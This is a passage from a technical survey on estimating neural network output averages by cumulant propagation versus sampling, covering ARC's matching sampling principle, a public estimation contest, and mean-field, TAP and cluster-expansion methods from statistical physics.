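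Even uncorrelated outputs are not quite independent at finite width n, because their joint distribution deviates from a Gaussian by order 1/n, and adding depth does not remove this deviation. Dunbar and Aaronson estimate that, for most activation functions, the width must grow exponentially with depth to make the dependence exponentially small in the depth.

They wanted nearly independent outputs so that they could restate a conjecture of ARC's. Roughly, the conjecture is that when a random circuit has a property too unlikely to be a coincidence, there is a short explanation that an efficient algorithm can check. Their version concerns tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, and the property is that no input of +1s and −1s makes every output negative. The checking algorithm must accept some explanation for every network with this property, but accept none for 99% of random networks.

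That is possible only if at most 1% of networks have the property, and the presumption of independence suggests that many more do. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the inputs behaved independently, about 37% of networks would have no such input that makes all the outputs negative. ARC's original version, for circuits on 3n bits, avoids this problem because it involves 2²ⁿ inputs, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing the forbidden output.

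## Accuracy and cost compared with random sampling

Cumulant propagation is worth using only if it gives a smaller error than Monte Carlo sampling for the same amount of computation. Wu and colleagues proved that it does in wide random networks of fixed depth, and measured gains of up to about 1,000-fold. Sampling still does better in deep, narrow networks. ARC conjectures much more broadly that every computation has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling.

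### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle, and states it in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). Consider a network with parameters θ and random inputs. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The principle says that every architecture has an estimator, and every θ has an explanation at most a constant factor longer than θ itself, such that for any ε the estimator:

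- takes at most a constant factor longer than 1/ε² runs of the network
- has a squared error of at most ε² times the variance
- is mechanistic

In this form, the explanation could contain the answer. ARC prevents this by giving the network a second input, a context c, and asking for the average output in each context. The error bound then applies on average over random contexts, and a short explanation cannot list the answers for all of them. The word "mechanistic" still has no formal definition, so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement.

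An explanation that nobody can find would be of little use, so ARC has another version of the principle, in which every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm. The explaining algorithm is given the same random choices as the training algorithm and takes at most a constant factor longer to run.

ARC argues that the principle is plausible using a hypothetical circuit with 100 input bits. Mean propagation estimates its average output as 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap, which is too large to be a coincidence among 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, so something about the circuit must account for it. Perhaps some gates share inputs, in which case the explanation can list the resulting correlations. Or perhaps only ten of the bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for that percentage,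 but the explanation can identify the ten bits so that the estimator can check every combination.

The ten-bit circuit also shows why the principle requires only that the estimator match sampling's accuracy. If there is time for just 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the combinations and assume 50% for the rest, but its squared error will be only a few times smaller than sampling's. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure to exploit, though the principle does not guarantee such gains.

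### Two theorems for random networks

Wu and colleagues proved two results for MLPs with independent normal weights, a fixed number of layers, and polynomial activation functions. Both concern the squared error, averaged over the random weights, as the width n grows. The target error ε can shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

- **Theorem 5.1:** the basic algorithm achieves a squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε².
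- **Theorem 5.2:** if ε² is at most of order 1/n², the factorized algorithm achieves it in time of order n/ε².

One run of the network takes about n² operations, so sampling needs time n²/ε². The basic algorithm matches this, and the factorized algorithm is n times faster. Neither algorithm needs an explanation as an extra input.

Both running times follow from the squared error of about 1/nᴷ that results from tracking cumulants up to order K. The basic algorithm takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. To reach a squared error of ε², it uses the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε². Since order K−1 is not enough, nᴷ⁻¹ is less than 1/ε², so nᴷ⁺¹ is less than n²/ε². Factorizing removes one power of n, which reduces this bound to n/ε².

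These bounds cover the worst case, in which ε² is slightly smaller than order K − 1 can achieve. If ε² is exactly 1/nᴷ, the gains are larger by another factor of n. For example, to reach a squared error of 1/n³, sampling takes about n⁵ operations, the basic algorithm about n⁴ and the factorized one about n³.

The theorems contain unspecified constants that depend on the depth and on K, so they do not establish how wide a network must be before the method outperforms sampling. They also do not cover ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe that the proofs can be extended to it. The theorems do not apply to a network of fixed width as ε goes to 0. Sampling can reach any accuracy in that case with enough runs, but nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match it.

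### Why the squared error is about 1/nᴷ

The proof starts by bounding the true cumulants. Wu and colleagues show that if shared neuron indices link all the cumulants in a product together, the sum of that product over every index grows only in proportion to n. For example, the sum of the squares of all cumulants of order r has nʳ terms and a total of about n, so a typical squared cumulant is about n¹⁻ʳ, or n times that if every neuron in the cumulant appears an even number of times.

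An algorithm that stops at order K drops the cumulants of order K + 1, whose squares are typically about 1/nᴷ. When K is odd, the cumulants of order K + 1 in which every neuron is repeated are larger, but the extra trace accounts for them. When K is even, the largest dropped cumulants in which every neuron is repeated have order K + 2, so their squares are also about 1/nᴷ.

It remains to show that the errors do not grow to a larger order on their way through the network. Wu and colleagues prove this one layer at a time:

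1. Assume that the squared error in every estimated cumulant is at most of order 1/nᴷ.
2. The linear step combines these errors using random weights of variance 2/n, which keeps the result at the same order.
3. In the nonlinear step, the diagrams that the algorithm drops are small enough to ignore. The diagrams it keeps can multiply an error by true cumulants, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality allows the proof to bound the two separately.
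4. At the last layer, the cumulant of order 1 is the mean output, so its squared error is also of order 1/nᴷ.

Each layer can multiply the error by a constant, which is why the theorems fix the depth.

### Measured accuracy

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. For each setting, they averaged the squared error over all output neurons and five random seeds. They estimated the true means from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples, far more than any of the algorithms' compute budgets would allow. They divided each error by the variance of a single run, so that sampling with N runs has an expected error of exactly 1/N.

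At width 256, the factorized algorithms had these results at equal numbers of arithmetic operations:

| Hidden layers | Result compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | larger error than sampling once K reaches 4 |

The algorithms are exact for networks with one hidden layer. Results were similar for tanh and for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. The algorithms' advantage over sampling also grows when they estimate the probability of a rare event.

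Better sampling narrows the gap only a little. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling replaces random inputs with points that a formula spreads more evenly. Wu and colleagues found that scrambled Sobol sequences, a standard choice, reduced the error by a factor of 1 to 10.

In networks with four hidden layers, the error fell with width as 1/nᴷ once the networks were wide enough. When Wu and colleagues removed the power cumulants and the extra trace from the algorithm, the error stopped falling with width, as their theory predicts, and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

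The main weakness of cumulant propagation is that its error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the normalised squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. At width 256, the measured errors grew roughly as Lᴷ in the deeper networks. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error by 4 at K = 2 and by 16 at K = 4, which is consistent with the method doing worse than sampling at eight layers. Sampling's normalised error doesn't depend on depth. Wu and colleagues believe a mechanistic method could share this property, but they have not found one.

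The algorithms also generally compare less well with sampling in elapsed time than in operation count, which is the basis for the 1,000-fold figure. On Nvidia B200 processors, they still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers. A small share of the operations, which the code runs inefficiently in Python, took most of the time. The code also does duplicate work that the operation counts leave out. Both problems look fixable.

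### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that hosts such competitions, ran a public contest to improve on these results. ARC acknowledged in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods break down as depth grows. The contest allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

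Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the mean of each neuron in the final layer. AIcrowd scores each program by multiplying its mean squared error by the share of the computing budget it used, subject to a minimum share. Lower scores are better. Public leaderboard scores are provisional because prizes depend on a separate run with new networks.

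AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives the settings for the contest's two main phases. Phase 2 closed to entries on 17 October.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Depth | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Depth divided by width | 1/8 | 1/64 |

Either budget allows about 65,000 runs of the network, so the two phases were about equally favourable to plain sampling, but they were very different for cumulant methods. If the conjectured (L/n)ᴷ scaling holds, moving from Phase 1 to Phase 2 reduces the normalised error at K = 3 by a factor of 8³ = 512. The Phase 2 networks have the same ratio of depth to width as the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100.

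#### Phase 1: sampling and cubature ahead

According to AIcrowd, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Most of the detailed figures come from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's digest of other participants' reports. In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026), the same participant, James Henry, measured ARC's own covariance propagation on 40 of the contest's networks. The table gives participants' self-reported errors and scores in units of 10⁻⁷, which do not all come from the same set of networks.

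| Method | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation, ARC's code | 628 | not entered |
| Covariance propagation with fitted corrections (Henry) | 58.9 | 9.97 |
| K = 3 with a fitted fourth-order correction (Team Puffi) | 26.6 | 16.5 |
| Plain sampling with the whole budget | 6.47 | 6.47 |
| Cubature (kaileh57) | 2.09 | 0.97 |
| Cubature combined with refined sampling (pranay212) | 1.55 | 1.23 |
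| Top entry on the public board (ednacob) | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Covariance propagation has about 100 times the error of plain sampling, but it uses very little compute. By Wu and colleagues' operation counts, it takes about as much compute as 900 runs of a Phase 1 network, or 1.4% of the budget. When jamesrahenry compared a basic method of this kind with sampling at equal compute, the two performed about equally at width 256 and depth 32. The leading sampling and cubature entries achieved lower error by using far more compute, often about half the budget, whereas covariance propagation has no way to use extra compute to reduce its error.

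The natural way to use more compute would be to track third-order cumulants, but by the same counts, the factorized K = 3 algorithm needs about twice the Phase 1 budget. It would also have improved accuracy little. The original forum post, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites a measurement by the participant hyojun_kwon in which K = 3 improved the estimate 46-fold at depth 4 but only 1.3-fold at depth 32. K = 4 ran out of memory at depth 16.

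Sampling is also easier in deep ReLU networks because their outputs on different inputs become more alike with depth, as the theory of random weights predicts, which leaves less variation to average out. One participant put the variance of a single run in Phase 1 at about 0.04, when the mean square of a final neuron is about 1.

Henry traced the failure of covariance propagation to the way errors combine across layers. A single step that starts from the true means and covariances of one layer has an error of 11.6 × 10⁻⁷. After 32 steps, the error is about 52 times larger. Replacing the estimated means with the true ones at every layer removes nearly all of this error. But replacing only the covariances makes the final estimate worse, because errors in the covariances had been partly cancelling errors in the means.

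This cancellation makes the method hard to repair one step at a time. Henry computed corrections from the true higher cumulants that greatly reduced the error of each step, but applying them at every layer made the final answer worse. Using training networks to fit the corrections to the errors of the whole chain instead reduced the error about 8.4-fold. However, the corrected method needs 4,096 sample runs per network to estimate some higher cumulants, so it is no longer purely mechanistic.

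Team Puffi had more success with a purely analytic method. It starts from K = 3 and replaces the full set of fourth-order cumulants with a compressed version that has a few fitted coefficients. On 30 test networks, its error was 77% lower than that of factorized K = 3 and 48% lower than that of K = 4, and it used a small fraction of the compute of K = 4. Its error was still almost eight times that of cubature on the same networks.

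Cubature replaces random inputs with a fixed, balanced set. Doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so one can average over the input's length exactly and only needs to approximate the average over directions. Several teams used the same 66,048 directions, which come from 129 sets of perpendicular axes in 256 dimensions. The sets are arranged so that any axis from one set makes the same angle, up to sign, with every axis of every other set. Averaging over these directions gives the exact result for any polynomial of degree 5 or less. Cubature can be entirely deterministic, but it still runs the network on individual inputs, so it is closer to sampling than to a mechanistic estimate.

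The participant kaileh57 proved that, under the infinite-width theory, replacing these directions with any other fixed set of the same size and nonnegative weights would reduce the expected squared error by at most about 0.02%. The top public entry had one-fifth of this approach's error at about half the budget. jamesrahenry infers that the entry must use negative weights or adapt to each network, but as of August its author had not explained it. AIcrowd had by then removed two entries with lower scores.

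Cumulant estimates were outperformed as direct predictors, but several strong entries used them to improve sampling. Team SOX used estimated means and variances to find neurons that are almost always on or almost always off, and devoted most of the computation to the uncertain ones. Team Puffi's best entry ran a cumulant method through nine layers and used the difference between its result and the sampled one to correct the final estimate. This correction lowered the error of the team's cubature method by 17.6%.

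#### Phase 2: wider and shallower networks

AIcrowd says the organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to make cumulant methods more competitive. This seems to have worked, since the one-person team 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* a factorized K = 3 entry at about tenth place on the public leaderboard, with a squared error of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ and a score of 5.40 × 10⁻⁹.

The correlation recursion for ReLU networks gives a rough estimate of sampling error. At depth 16, the estimated variance of a single run is about 0.07, so 65,000 runs would have a squared error of about 10⁻⁶. The K = 3 entry's error is about 50 times smaller, and the entry used a quarter of the budget. Wu and colleagues' published algorithm would have needed about four times the budget, so the participant seems to have cut its computation by a factor of roughly 16.

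This is good evidence that a purely analytic method can beat plain sampling well outside the sizes that Wu and colleagues tested. It does not settle whether ARC's prediction about the best possible algorithm is correct, because the entry was some way behind the leaders and refined sampling can do much better than plain sampling.

Mixed methods also appeared in Phase 2. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that gives 75% weight to a form of covariance propagation and 25% to Monte Carlo sampling. Its author reports a result 25% better than the baseline on 100 public networks. Averaging helps because the two methods tend to make different errors.

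### Can a mechanistic estimator always do strictly better?

ARC also explored whether it could strengthen the matching sampling principle to guarantee beating random sampling rather than only matching it. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report the outcome in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, a note dated 4 December. They measure performance by cumulative squared error, which is the sum of an estimator's squared errors at budgets of one run, two runs, three runs and so on.

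For sampling, this total is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, but so slowly that the first million terms add up to only about 14.4. To keep the total finite, an estimator's errors must fall slightly faster than 1/N. An improvement over 1/N by a factor that grows like a power of log N is enough. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always achieves this.

Hilton and colleagues found mechanistic estimators with a finite total for several problems, including:

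- the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random k-CNF formula (a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of k given literals to be true)
- the value of a contraction of random tensors, which means multiplying random arrays together and summing over their shared indices
- the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations, even when an adversary chooses the operations

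After ARC had worked on the general conjecture for about six months, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC verified in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample involves a process that follows a path through a long series of random lookup tables. Paths that start in different places tend to meet, and once they meet they stay together. A program can therefore store some paths in advance and jump along them, which takes far fewer rounds of computation than following every table in turn.

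The counterexample disproves only a version of the conjecture stated in terms of how many times an estimator looks up values in a random table. Extending the result to ordinary running time may require assuming that some problem is hard to compute, so Hilton and colleagues describe the main conjecture as very likely false. They say that the counterexample does not contradict the matching sampling principle, which requires only that an estimator do as well as random sampling.

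ARC had wanted the stronger conjecture because, if a mechanistic estimator could always achieve a finite total, researchers could search for estimators with that property instead of relying on the informal word "mechanistic". AI systems are much better at working towards a formal target of this kind. But quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which is not mechanistic, often has a finite total too, so this test would not have excluded some of the methods that ARC wanted to exclude. ARC still finds the property useful as a guide when it sets problems for AI systems, but it no longer prioritises this line of research.

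## Mean-field theory and its corrections: TAP, Plefka and cluster expansions

Physicists had to estimate averages over many dependent variables long before neural networks existed. In a magnet, neighbouring atoms influence each other, so there is no order in which to work through them one at a time. The simplest estimate treats the atoms as independent. Expansions in the interaction strength then add back the correlations that this estimate ignores.

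### The Ising model and its partition function

The Ising model is a simplified magnet made of N spins, s₁ to s_N, each equal to +1 or −1. A positive coupling Jᵢⱼ makes spins i and j tend to agree, and a negative one makes them tend to disagree. A field hᵢ pushes spin i towards +1 if it is positive and towards −1 if it is negative. The probability of a configuration is

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ) / Z,

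where the first sum runs over pairs of spins. The partition function Z is the sum of the exponential over all 2ᴺ configurations. Raising the temperature divides all the couplings and fields by the same factor, so "high temperature" and "weak coupling" mean the same thing here.

Most methods estimate log Z, because its derivatives with respect to the fields are the cumulants of the spins. The derivative with respect to hᵢ is the mean mᵢ, and the derivative of mᵢ with respect to hⱼ is the covariance of sᵢ and sⱼ. Z is 2ᴺ times the average of the exponential over N fair coin flips, so estimating it is another case of finding a computation's average output.

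### Naive mean field as the best independent approximation

Let q be a distribution in which the spins are independent and have means mᵢ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the true distribution is log Z minus

Σ Jᵢⱼmᵢmⱼ + Σ hᵢmᵢ + Σ S(mᵢ),

where S(m) is the entropy of a single spin with mean m. The divergence is never negative, so this expression is a lower bound on log Z, and the closest q is the one that makes it largest. The derivative of S(m) is −artanh m. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero therefore gives the naive mean-field equation:

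mᵢ = tanh(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼmⱼ).

In mean-field theory, each spin responds to the average values of its neighbours as if those were constants. *Inverse statistical problems* (2017), a review of methods for inferring couplings from data, derives the equations for the means from this approximation. One usually solves them by guessing the means and repeatedly substituting them into the equations.

Covariance propagation also picks the closest distribution from a simple family, but it measures the divergence in the opposite direction. The closest distribution is then the one with the true means and covariances. We can calculate these after one step of a known computation, but not here, where the true means are the unknowns.

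We can test the approximation on two spins with coupling J and no field. The spins agree in two configurations and disagree in the other two, so Z = 2eᴶ + 2e⁻ᴶ = 4 cosh J. The coupling raises log Z by log cosh J, which is 0.1201 at J = 0.5. For J up to 1, the only solution of the mean-field equation m = tanh(Jm) is m = 0, so the estimated increase is 0.

At J = 1.5 the equation also has solutions at m = ±0.86, which give a higher bound than m = 0. The true mean is still 0, because flipping both spins leaves every probability unchanged. The spins agree 95% of the time, but they are as likely to be both −1 as both +1. No independent distribution can represent this, so the closest one puts most of its probability on one of the two cases.

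This error becomes less serious in a large magnet. *Mean field theory of spin glasses* (Zamponi, 2010) considers a magnet in which all pairs attract equally. Below a critical temperature, the magnet stays near one of two opposite magnetisations for a time that grows exponentially with N. An observer would therefore see a non-zero average, as the mean-field equation predicts.

### Plefka's expansion

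In 1982 Plefka found a systematic way to restore the missing covariances. It holds the means fixed while turning the couplings on gradually. Multiply every coupling by λ, which rises from 0 to 1, and keep adjusting the fields so that the means stay at chosen values mᵢ. Let A be log Z minus the sum of each field times its mean. At λ = 0 the spins are independent and A is Σ S(mᵢ). As λ rises, A changes at the rate

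dA/dλ = Σ Jᵢⱼ E[sᵢsⱼ] = Σ Jᵢⱼ (mᵢmⱼ + Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ)).

The changing fields add nothing to this rate because the means are fixed. If we presume independence, the covariances are zero and A rises by Σ Jᵢⱼmᵢmⱼ in total, which gives the naive mean-field result again.

For the next order we need the covariances when λ is small. A weak coupling multiplies the probability of each configuration by about 1 + λJᵢⱼ(sᵢ − mᵢ)(sⱼ − mⱼ). A spin with mean m has variance 1 − m², so the covariance is about λJᵢⱼ(1 − mᵢ²)(1 − mⱼ²). Adding this up as λ goes from 0 to 1 introduces a factor of 1/2:

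A ≈ Σ S(mᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼmᵢmⱼ + ½ Σ Jᵢⱼ²(1 − mᵢ²)(1 − mⱼ²).

To estimate log Z for the original fields, we add Σ hᵢmᵢ and look for means at which the derivative is zero. They satisfy

mᵢ = tanh(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼmⱼ − mᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ²(1 − mⱼ²)).

Thouless, Anderson and Palmer proposed this correction in 1977, so physicists call these the TAP equations and the last term the reaction term or Onsager term. As *Inverse statistical problems* notes, Bogolyubov and colleagues had applied similar ideas to ordinary magnets eight years before Plefka.

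For two spins with mean 0, the exact covariance at coupling λJ is tanh(λJ), and integrating J tanh(λJ) over λ from 0 to 1 gives the true gain, log cosh J. The second-order estimate replaces tanh(λJ) with λJ and gives J²/2. At J = 0.5 this is 0.125, which is 4% above the true value of 0.1201.

At J = 1.5 the only solution of the TAP equations is m = 0, which is the correct mean. But TAP's second-order estimate of the gain in log Z is 1.125, while the true gain is 0.855. The naive estimate, 0.230, was guaranteed to be a lower bound, but the second-order estimate is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound. By J = 3 the TAP equations also have false solutions, with means near ±0.99.

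### What the reaction term removes

The naive equation counts some of a spin's own influence as if it came from its neighbours. Spin i acts on its neighbour j like a field of strength Jᵢⱼmᵢ, which shifts j's mean by about Jᵢⱼmᵢ(1 − mⱼ²). That shift adds Jᵢⱼ²mᵢ(1 − mⱼ²) to the field on i. Spin i should respond only to the mean that j would have if i were absent, so the reaction term subtracts this contribution.

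With a field of 0.5 on each of the two spins and J = 0.5, the true mean of each spin is 0.615. Naive mean field gives 0.688 because it lets each spin's mean increase its own effective field through the other spin. The TAP equations give 0.610, which removes over 90% of the error.

*Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models* (2026) applies the same subtraction to machine-learning models whose output depends on a few weighted sums of a high-dimensional input. Its TAP formula starts from naive mean field, adds the effect of each observation, and subtracts the self-interaction that this creates. Belief propagation, which the next section covers, avoids the self-interaction by computing each message without the recipient's own contribution. It leads to the TAP equations when every spin has many weak couplings.

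### Third and higher orders

In 1991, Georges and Yedidia gave a procedure for continuing Plefka's expansion. When all the means are zero, the third-order term in log Z is the sum of JᵢⱼJⱼₖJₖᵢ over all triangles of spins. The fourth-order term contains loops of four spins and −J⁴/12 for each pair. For two spins at J = 0.5, the −J⁴/12 term lowers the estimate from 0.125 to 0.1198.

The triangle term captures information that second-order estimates miss. An example is three spins with no field and the same coupling J between each pair. If J = 0.5, the couplings favor equal spins, and all three pairs can be equal at once. If J = −0.5, they favor opposite spins, but at most two of the three pairs can be opposite. The true gains in log Z are 0.454 and 0.256, respectively. The second-order estimate is 0.375 in both cases because it depends only on J². Adding the third-order term gives 0.500 and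 0.250, which puts the two cases in the right order but overestimates the gain for the positive coupling.

Each further order takes more work, and *High-temperature Expansions and Message Passing Algorithms* (2019) points out that the procedure cannot produce a formula for an arbitrary order. One way around this is to find a pattern in the terms and sum a family of them at once. *Dynamical Variational Theory of Stochastic Reaction Networks* (2026) does this after adapting Plefka's expansion to chemical reaction networks that change over time. It proposes a form for the corrections beyond second order, which extends the method to realistic reaction rates.

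### Where the TAP equations hold and where they fail

In some large systems, almost all higher-order terms become negligible. Suppose each of N spins attracts every other with strength J/N. There are about N²/2 pairs, and each contributes at most J²/(2N²) at second order, so the total second-order correction stays below J²/4 while log Z grows in proportion to N. Naive mean field then gives the correct log Z per spin in the limit of large N.

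The TAP equations were designed for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, where each coupling is a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1/N, divided by the temperature T. A typical coupling has size around 1/√N, which is much larger than 1/N, and squaring removes its random sign. When all the spins have mean zero, the second-order terms therefore add up to N/(4T²), which is proportional to N, like the rest of log Z. The third-order terms keep their random signs, so the contributions from about N³/6 triangles, each around 1/N^(3/2) in size, cancel enough that their total does not grow with N. The terms up to second order are therefore enough to get log Z per spin, provided that the expansion converges.

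Plefka (2020), in *The marginal stability of the metastable TAP states*, restates two conditions for convergence in this model:

- the average of (1 − mᵢ²)² over the spins must be less than T²
- the average of 2mᵢ²(1 − mᵢ²) must be less than T²

Physicists generally accept the condition on (1 − mᵢ²)². When every mean mᵢ is zero, the condition reduces to T > 1, and T = 1 is the temperature at which the model enters its spin-glass phase, where spins freeze in irregular patterns. The other condition is disputed. Plefka defends it with the case in which every mᵢ² equals 1 − T. This case violates the condition below T = 2/3, and below T = 0.256 it gives a negative entropy, which is impossible for two-valued spins.

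The solution mᵢ = 0 shows how the equations fail below T = 1. Its entropy per spin is log 2 − 1/(4T²), which is negative below T = 0.60. Zamponi explains that the solution is already wrong between 0.60 and 1, but nothing in the equations shows this. The usual stability test checks whether a small change in the means would lower the free energy. By that test, the solution appears stable at every temperature except T = 1, where it is borderline. The terms dropped from the expansion would have shown the instability. Plefka's criterion detects the problem because it tests whether the expansion converges and does not rely on the truncated result.

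Below T = 1 the equations also have other solutions, whose number grows exponentially with N. By Plefka's count, at temperatures up to 0.367, nearly all of these solutions that satisfy both conditions lie at the boundary of the disputed condition.

Mathematicians have since found versions of the theory that work at low temperatures. *TAP variational formula for 2-spin models with general interaction matrix and marginality* (2026) describes the reaction term as the free energy of the system that remains once the means are fixed. The second-order formula is correct only if that remaining system behaves as it would at high temperature. *The Legendre structure of the TAP complexity for the Ising spin glass* (2026) recounts how Chen, Panchenko and Subag replaced the formula with a more general term. In statistics, *Proof of The TAP Free Energy for High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) proves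 a TAP formula for regression at all temperatures when the coefficients have a uniform prior on a sphere.

### Cluster expansions

A cluster expansion writes log Z as a sum over connected groups of interactions. For the Ising model without fields, it starts from an exact identity. Since sᵢsⱼ is always +1 or −1,

exp(Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ) = cosh Jᵢⱼ × (1 + sᵢsⱼ tanh Jᵢⱼ).

Multiplying these factors together for all pairs gives a sum with one term for each set of pairs. A term averages to zero over fair coin flips unless every spin appears in it an even number of times, so only sets made of closed loops survive. Each surviving set splits into connected pieces, which physicists call polymers, and a polymer's weight is the product of tanh Jᵢⱼ over its pairs. Z is then 2ᴺ, times the product of all the cosh Jᵢⱼ, times a sum over collections of polymers that share no spins.

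Taking the logarithm of that last sum removes the disconnected collections. The textbook chapter *Cluster Expansion* (Friedli and Velenik, 2017) shows that the result is a sum over clusters. A cluster is a list of polymers, possibly with repeats, that cannot be divided into two groups with no spins in common. Similarly, joint cumulants vanish when their variables split into independent groups.

A triangle of spins has just one polymer, with weight z = tanh³J, so the sum over collections is 1 + z. The clusters consist of one copy of the triangle, two copies, three copies and so on, and they reproduce the familiar series

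log(1 + z) = z − z²/2 + z³/3 − …

At J = 0.5 the weight is 0.0987. Keeping only the single triangle gives a gain in log Z of 0.459, compared with the true 0.454. At J = −0.5 it gives 0.262, compared with 0.256. The error at J = 0.5 is about a tenth of that of third-order Plefka, because the factors of cosh J already include each pair's contribution to every order.

### When the series converges

Z is a finite sum, but its logarithm is an infinite series that may diverge. Kotecký and Preiss (1986), in *Cluster expansion for abstract polymer models*, gave a widely used condition that guarantees convergence. One must be able to assign a positive number a(γ) to each polymer γ so that, for every polymer γ*,

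Σ |w(γ)| exp(a(γ)) ≤ a(γ*),

where w(γ) is the weight of γ and the sum runs over all polymers that share a spin with γ*, including γ* itself. In other words, the polymers that touch any given one must have a small total weight. The number of possible polymers grows exponentially with their size, so the weights have to shrink faster than that.

For the triangle, the condition is |z|eᵃ ≤ a. The best choice is a = 1, which guarantees convergence for |z| up to 1/e, or about 0.37, and so for J up to 0.90. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the series converges whenever |z| < 1, which holds for every finite J. *Cluster expansion for abstract polymer models. New bounds from an old approach* shows that Dobrushin's later condition gives the exact limit of 1 in this one-polymer case.

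The region where convergence is guaranteed can be small. For spins on a grid, Friedli and Velenik prove convergence at very high temperature, but not all the way down to the critical temperature. They also prove it at very low temperature and in strong fields, by defining the polymers differently. In a strong positive field nearly every spin is +1, so the polymers are connected islands of −1 spins. At low temperature they are the boundaries between regions of opposite spin. All three cases are far from the critical point, near which distant spins become correlated.

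### Truncation with a guarantee

When the condition holds with a margin, a cluster's contribution falls exponentially with its size, so an algorithm needs to list only the small clusters. For systems of size G in which each part interacts with a bounded number of others, *Approximate Counting in Local Lemma Regimes* (2025) shows that clusters of size up to about log(G/ε) are enough to estimate Z to within a relative error ε. Listing them takes time exponential in that cluster size, and therefore polynomial in G and 1/ε.

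*The C-3PO Framework* (2026) uses the same kind of truncation on counting problems that have no known efficient general algorithm. It combines several expansions, each around a different reference arrangement, much as low-temperature expansions start from an ordered magnet. Physicists also use the convergence condition purely for proofs. For example, *Stability of mixed-state phases under weak decoherence* (2025) uses it to show that certain phases of quantum matter survive weak noise.

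*Approximate Counting for Mixed p-Spin Glasses in Weak External Fields* (Qiang Wu, 2026) gives a cluster-expansion algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model at high temperature. The TAP formula is accurate per spin, but its error in log Z may not shrink as N grows, and an error of 1 in log Z makes Z wrong by a factor of 2.7. Wu's algorithm brings the error in log Z below any chosen ε, with high probability, in time polynomial in N and 1/ε. It requires external fields no larger than about N^(−1/4). The algorithm is not entirely mechanistic, because it uses a randomised method to estimate part of the truncated sum.

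### Comparison with cumulant propagation

Cumulant propagation also adds up connected terms and drops the rest, as in the diagram formula for neural networks. The triangle of spins shows how closely the methods correspond. Before normalisation, the probability of a configuration is a product of three factors, one for each pair of spins. If the spins are fair coin flips, any two of these factors are independent but the three together are not, like X, Y and XY in the earlier parity example. Multiplying the factors' means gives cosh³J, and tracking covariances doesn't change this estimate because they are all zero. The third-order cumulant of the factors is sinh³J, and adding it gives the exact average of the product. A cluster expansion needs infinitely many terms for the same triangle, but in a large system it has the advantage of working with log Z, where the contributions of separate triangles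 add.

The larger difference is that cumulant propagation follows a computation forward. In a feedforward network, no neuron affects the ones before it, so cumulant propagation needs no reaction term and gives a single answer in one pass. In an Ising model, the spins all influence each other, so their means have to satisfy a set of equations together, and those equations can have several solutions.

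The naive mean-field equation has the form of a tanh layer. *Correspondence Between Ising Machines and Neural Networks* (2025) uses this to show that an Ising machine (hardware that behaves like an Ising model) can imitate a neural network if the machine's average spins stay close to the mean-field solution. The paper proves that this solution is unique at high enough temperature and uses a Plefka-type expansion to estimate how far the true averages are from it.

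The conditions for accuracy differ as well. Kotecký and Preiss's condition covers every system whose interactions are weak enough, whatever their pattern. Wu and colleagues' theorems about neural networks require random weights, and the argument for dropping the third order in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model requires random couplings. *Inverse statistical problems* cautions that higher orders of Plefka's expansion may matter when the couplings are not independent draws from one distribution, and the weights of a trained network are not independent draws either.

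## Belief propagation and the effect of loops

Naive mean field treats every variable as independent of its neighbours. Belief propagation keeps the dependence between variables that interact directly, and assumes independence only between separate branches of the network that meet at the same variable. In *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms*, Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss (2004) note that researchers have invented equivalent algorithms many times, for purposes including error correction, signal processing and statistical physics. These algorithms are exact on networks without loops, but on other networks they give approximations that are sometimes poor.

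### Factor graphs and messages

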